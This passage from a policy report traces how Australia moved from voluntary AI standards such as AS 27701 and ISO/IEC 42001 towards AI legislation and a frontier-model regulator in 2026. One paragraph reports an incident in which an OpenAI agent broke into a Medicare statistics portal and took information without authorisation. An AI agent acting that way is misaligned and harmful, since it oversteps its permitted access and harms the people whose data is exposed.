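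SC 42 is now working on how to assess AI systems themselves. A draft of ISO/IEC 42007, which had reached the enquiry stage by June 2026, gives guidance on designing schemes to check whether AI systems meet requirements. It is only a high-level framework, so whoever runs a scheme will still have to choose the metrics, test data and pass mark.

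## Privacy, data, security and the move to law in Australia

The remaining recommendations were for action within Australia on matters such as privacy and security. Standards Australia could do some of this itself by adopting international standards, but much of it depended on the federal government.

### Privacy

Privacy laws in different countries are similar but differ in detail, so a company that operates in several has to show compliance several times. Standards Australia proposed to harmonise existing privacy standards. Hickin of Microsoft Australia welcomed the proposal at the roadmap's launch, saying it would help companies that operate globally. Bushell-Embling (2020), in *Standards Australia publishes AI roadmap*, describes the proposal as a response to public concern about how organisations manage people's data.

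The best match for that proposal is AS 27701:2022, a privacy management standard that Standards Australia published on 11 February 2022. An organisation that follows it extends its information security management system to cover personal information. This includes documenting why it collects the information, assessing the privacy impact, and letting people see and correct what it holds. Standards Australia's catalogue entry, *AS 27701:2022* (2022), lists the standard as a modified adoption of ISO/IEC 27701:2019. The modifications are two new appendices, ZA and ZB.

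Christie (2023) explains in *AS 27701* that these additions map the standard's controls to Australian and New Zealand privacy law. The international text already had a similar mapping to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Under the controls, for example, a company that sends customer records to an overseas AI supplier should document the basis for the transfer, list the countries where the data may go, and record what it disclosed, to whom and when. Christie matches these controls to Australian Privacy Principle 6, on using and disclosing personal information, and Principle 8, on sending it overseas.

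The mapping helps a company find the relevant law but doesn't show that the company complies with it. Christie, a lawyer who strongly recommends the standard, accepts that a company still has to adapt its privacy policy to Australian requirements. Like the GDPR, the standard has separate controls for organisations that decide how to use data and for those that process it on someone else's behalf, but Australian law doesn't make this distinction. Christie therefore thinks an Australian company that processes data for others has to apply both sets of controls.

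It isn't clear whether the roadmap prompted the adoption or it would have happened anyway. ISO and IEC published the international standard in August 2019, seven months before the roadmap. *Standards set the scene for securing data*, a 2020 article in GovTech Review, reports that a committee already intended to modify the standard for Australian use, but doesn't mention the roadmap.

AS 27701 has since fallen behind the international text. ISO and IEC replaced the 2019 edition in October 2025, but Standards Australia still lists the 2022 Australian version as current. The final draft of the new edition no longer described the standard as an extension to the information security standards (ISO, 2025). Local changes make such delays more likely, because a committee has to revise the appendices as well as republish the text.

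There are also reasons not to rush an adoption. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI 2023) opposed a proposal to consult Australians on adopting a standard while ISO was still consulting on it, because ISO might make late changes. It also wanted a new assessment of the net benefit to Australia once the international text was final.

A privacy rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026 will show the limits of the mapping. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect a person. Human review of the output does not by itself exempt a decision, according to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026). A lender whose software scores loan applications will therefore have to disclose this even if a loan officer makes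 every final decision.

AS 27701 has a control on automated decisions, but in the international text it covers only decisions that rely solely on automated processing. The Australian appendices also predate the new rule, but a careful lender would still find it, because organisations following the standard must identify the privacy laws that apply to them.

### Security

In the roadmap, Standards Australia asked the federal government to support a security-by-design initiative. Security by design means building protection against attack into a system from the start.

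The government later promoted security by design through the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which in April 2023 joined agencies from the United States and several other countries in publishing principles for software makers. But the project was US-led and covered software in general, and nothing seems to connect it with the roadmap.

A legal requirement may follow. In November 2026 the government proposed requiring frontier AI companies, those with the most advanced models, to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). This is close to security by design, but it was a response to a security breach, and it would leave out most of the organisations the roadmap was about. A hospital that builds a small diagnostic model, for example, wouldn't be a frontier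 company.

Ministers have also promised "safety by design", which protects people from harm caused by the system. Security by design, which protects the system from attackers, isn't enough for this, because a chatbot that nobody can hack may still give a teenager dangerous advice. In July 2026 the Attorney-General's Department listed a digital duty of care among the government's priorities. The duty would require AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harms proactively.

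### From voluntary standard to legislation

In its 2019 discussion paper, Standards Australia described a range of possible intervention, from a voluntary standard, through government endorsement and reference in regulation, to legislation. Software that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first can illustrate the four steps:

- **Voluntary standard.** The supplier may follow ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, and the hospital may ask for a certificate, but neither has to.
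- **Government endorsement.** The health department recommends the standard. Suppliers can still ignore it, though they may lose sales.
- **Reference in regulation, or "call-up".** A regulation says that suppliers must comply with AS ISO/IEC 42001, so its requirements become binding on them.
- **Legislation.** Parliament sets the duties itself, with or without reference to a standard.

Calling up a standard in law saves officials from writing technical rules, but it gives part of that job to an unelected committee. Under federal law, a regulation can normally adopt only an edition that exists when the regulation takes effect, unless the Act behind it allows later editions. A committee therefore can't change the law just by revising its standard, but the law can become outdated. For example, if a regulation had called up AS 27701, it would now rely on the 2013 editions of two information security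 standards, both since superseded.

Federal AI policy stayed mostly voluntary until 2026. The 2021 AI Action Plan put no new obligations on companies. In September 2024 the industry department published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which has ten recommended practices, called "guardrails", for organisations that develop or use AI. The guardrails align with ISO/IEC 42001, so the government was partly endorsing that standard. But a company can follow the guardrails without buying ISO/IEC 42001 or seeking certification.

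At the same time, the department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Nine closely matched the voluntary ones, and the tenth would have required conformity assessments, which check that a system or its developer meets the rules. Standards would have been an obvious basis for those checks, so the proposal was probably SC 42's best chance so far of having its work referenced in Australian law. The government later stepped back from the plan, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *AI rules built for the Top End*.

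Instead, in October 2025 the government published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and was again voluntary. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), from the law firm Baker McKenzie, contrasts this approach with a comprehensive AI Act.

The National AI Plan followed in December 2025. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for responding to harms and upholding best practice, and promises targeted laws where needed. An organisation could offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or other evidence of best practice.

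The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate inquiry into AI on 1 April, 16 months after the inquiry's final report. It includes a goal of embedding Australian values in international standards, which is meant to influence their content and doesn't make any of them binding in Australia. None of the policies up to that point had made an SC 42 standard compulsory.

### The Australian Standards for AI

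The policy changed on 15 July 2026, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI". Despite the name, these are planned laws and not documents of Standards Australia. The word "standard" now has several meanings in Australian AI policy:

| Name | Who writes it | Does anyone have to follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AS ISO/IEC 42001 and similar Australian Standards | ISO and IEC committees write the text, and Standards Australia adopts it | Only if a law or contract says so |
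| Voluntary AI Safety Standard | Federal industry department | No |
| Australian Government AI technical standard | Digital Transformation Agency | It supports federal agencies and doesn't bind companies |
| Australian Standards for AI | Office of AI, for Parliament to pass | Yes, once they are law |

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the technical standard in July 2025 to help agencies use AI transparently, accountably and safely.

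The July announcement was mostly about data centres. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised clear rules for large ones. Operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when the grid needs it, and use water as efficiently as possible. The government also promised that companies would not train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. It expects to legislate early in 2027.

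On the same day, the government set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Its task is to coordinate the design of the standards and the legislation, according to PM&C's *Office of AI*.

White & Case's *Australian AI Update* interprets the change as a sign that the government has decided AI needs purpose-built regulation. That was only partly true in July. The rules for data centres were specific, but the announcement contained little about how AI systems should behave. Five days later the government released its consumer safety priorities, which leave much of the regulation of AI behaviour to a digital duty of care, privacy reform, workplace safety and consumer law. By late November it had released draft bills on the duty of care and privacy. Neely's description of a series of obligations "each on its own timetable" seems more accurate.

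National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, backed the plan in August. At that stage, the law firm Clayton Utz could not tell what the proposed conditions on "delivering AI training" would be (*Nine governments, one rulebook*). PM&C gave more detail in a September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026). The public could respond from 18 September to 9 October, according to PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*.

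International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that the proposals apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more and to organisations that train AI at large scale in Australia. The data centres would have to become net producers of clean energy over time. The organisations would have to meet minimum safety and security rules and report certain AI incidents to the federal government. Albanese said it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk".

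The plan grew in November because of an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and took information without authorisation. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 10 November Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The standards would now apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, including those that train their models elsewhere. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would have to disclose their safety frameworks and allow outside evaluation of their models.

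The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the evaluations, and the regulator could penalise companies that refuse them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider changing criminal law, possibly by creating an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. On 10 November, the government didn't say how large the penalties would be.

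### A possible role for SC 42's standards

The government has not announced any role for SC 42's standards or for Standards Australia in these laws. Neither appears in the July announcement, the Office of AI's description of its work, the list of consultation topics or the consultation paper's headings. The bill, or regulations under it, could still incorporate a standard.

For rules on data centres, the standards from SC 39, another JTC 1 subcommittee, are more relevant than SC 42's, which would be of little use. ISO/IEC 30134-2, for example, defines power usage effectiveness as the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. If a centre draws an average of 30 megawatts over a year and 24 megawatts reach the equipment, its power usage effectiveness is 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25. Parliament could set a maximum value and refer to the standard for the method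 of measurement.

SC 42's standards are more relevant to the duties planned for frontier companies. A company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its risk management and keep records for the regulator. But the government wants outsiders to check the model itself, which ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't cover, so a regulator would have to add its own limits and tests.

The government also has to find people who can do the testing. The Australian Computer Society asked it to set capability requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that audit management systems, so it doesn't meet that need. SC 42's newer projects on red teaming might eventually help, but such projects can take years. A law passed in early 2027 could therefore initially refer only to standards that already exist or are nearly finished.

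### Paying to read the rules

If a law incorporated these standards, people would have to pay to read part of it, although Acts of Parliament themselves are free to read. Intertek Inform sells AS ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, for A$213.50. AS 27701 and AS ISO/IEC 42001 cost A$242.18 each, so single-user copies of all three cost A$697.86. Users of AS 27701 also need the information security standards it extends. A patient who thinks a hospital's software treated them unfairly would have to pay to find out what the supplier should have done.

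The European Court of Justice considered a similar problem in March 2024, in a case about safety standards for toys and other products. It held that standards the EU had officially recognised were part of EU law, and that an overriding public interest justified giving the public access to them. The ruling doesn't apply in Australia, but its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a standard that a regulation makes compulsory.

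Standards Australia has good reasons to charge for voluntary standards. Sales help pay for a system in which most of the experts are volunteers, and Standards Australia can't give away identical adoptions because ISO and IEC own the copyright in the text. These reasons are much weaker for compulsory standards, since the government could pay for free public access to the few editions it makes compulsory. It could also write the requirements in its own words, as it did with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which anyone can read for free.
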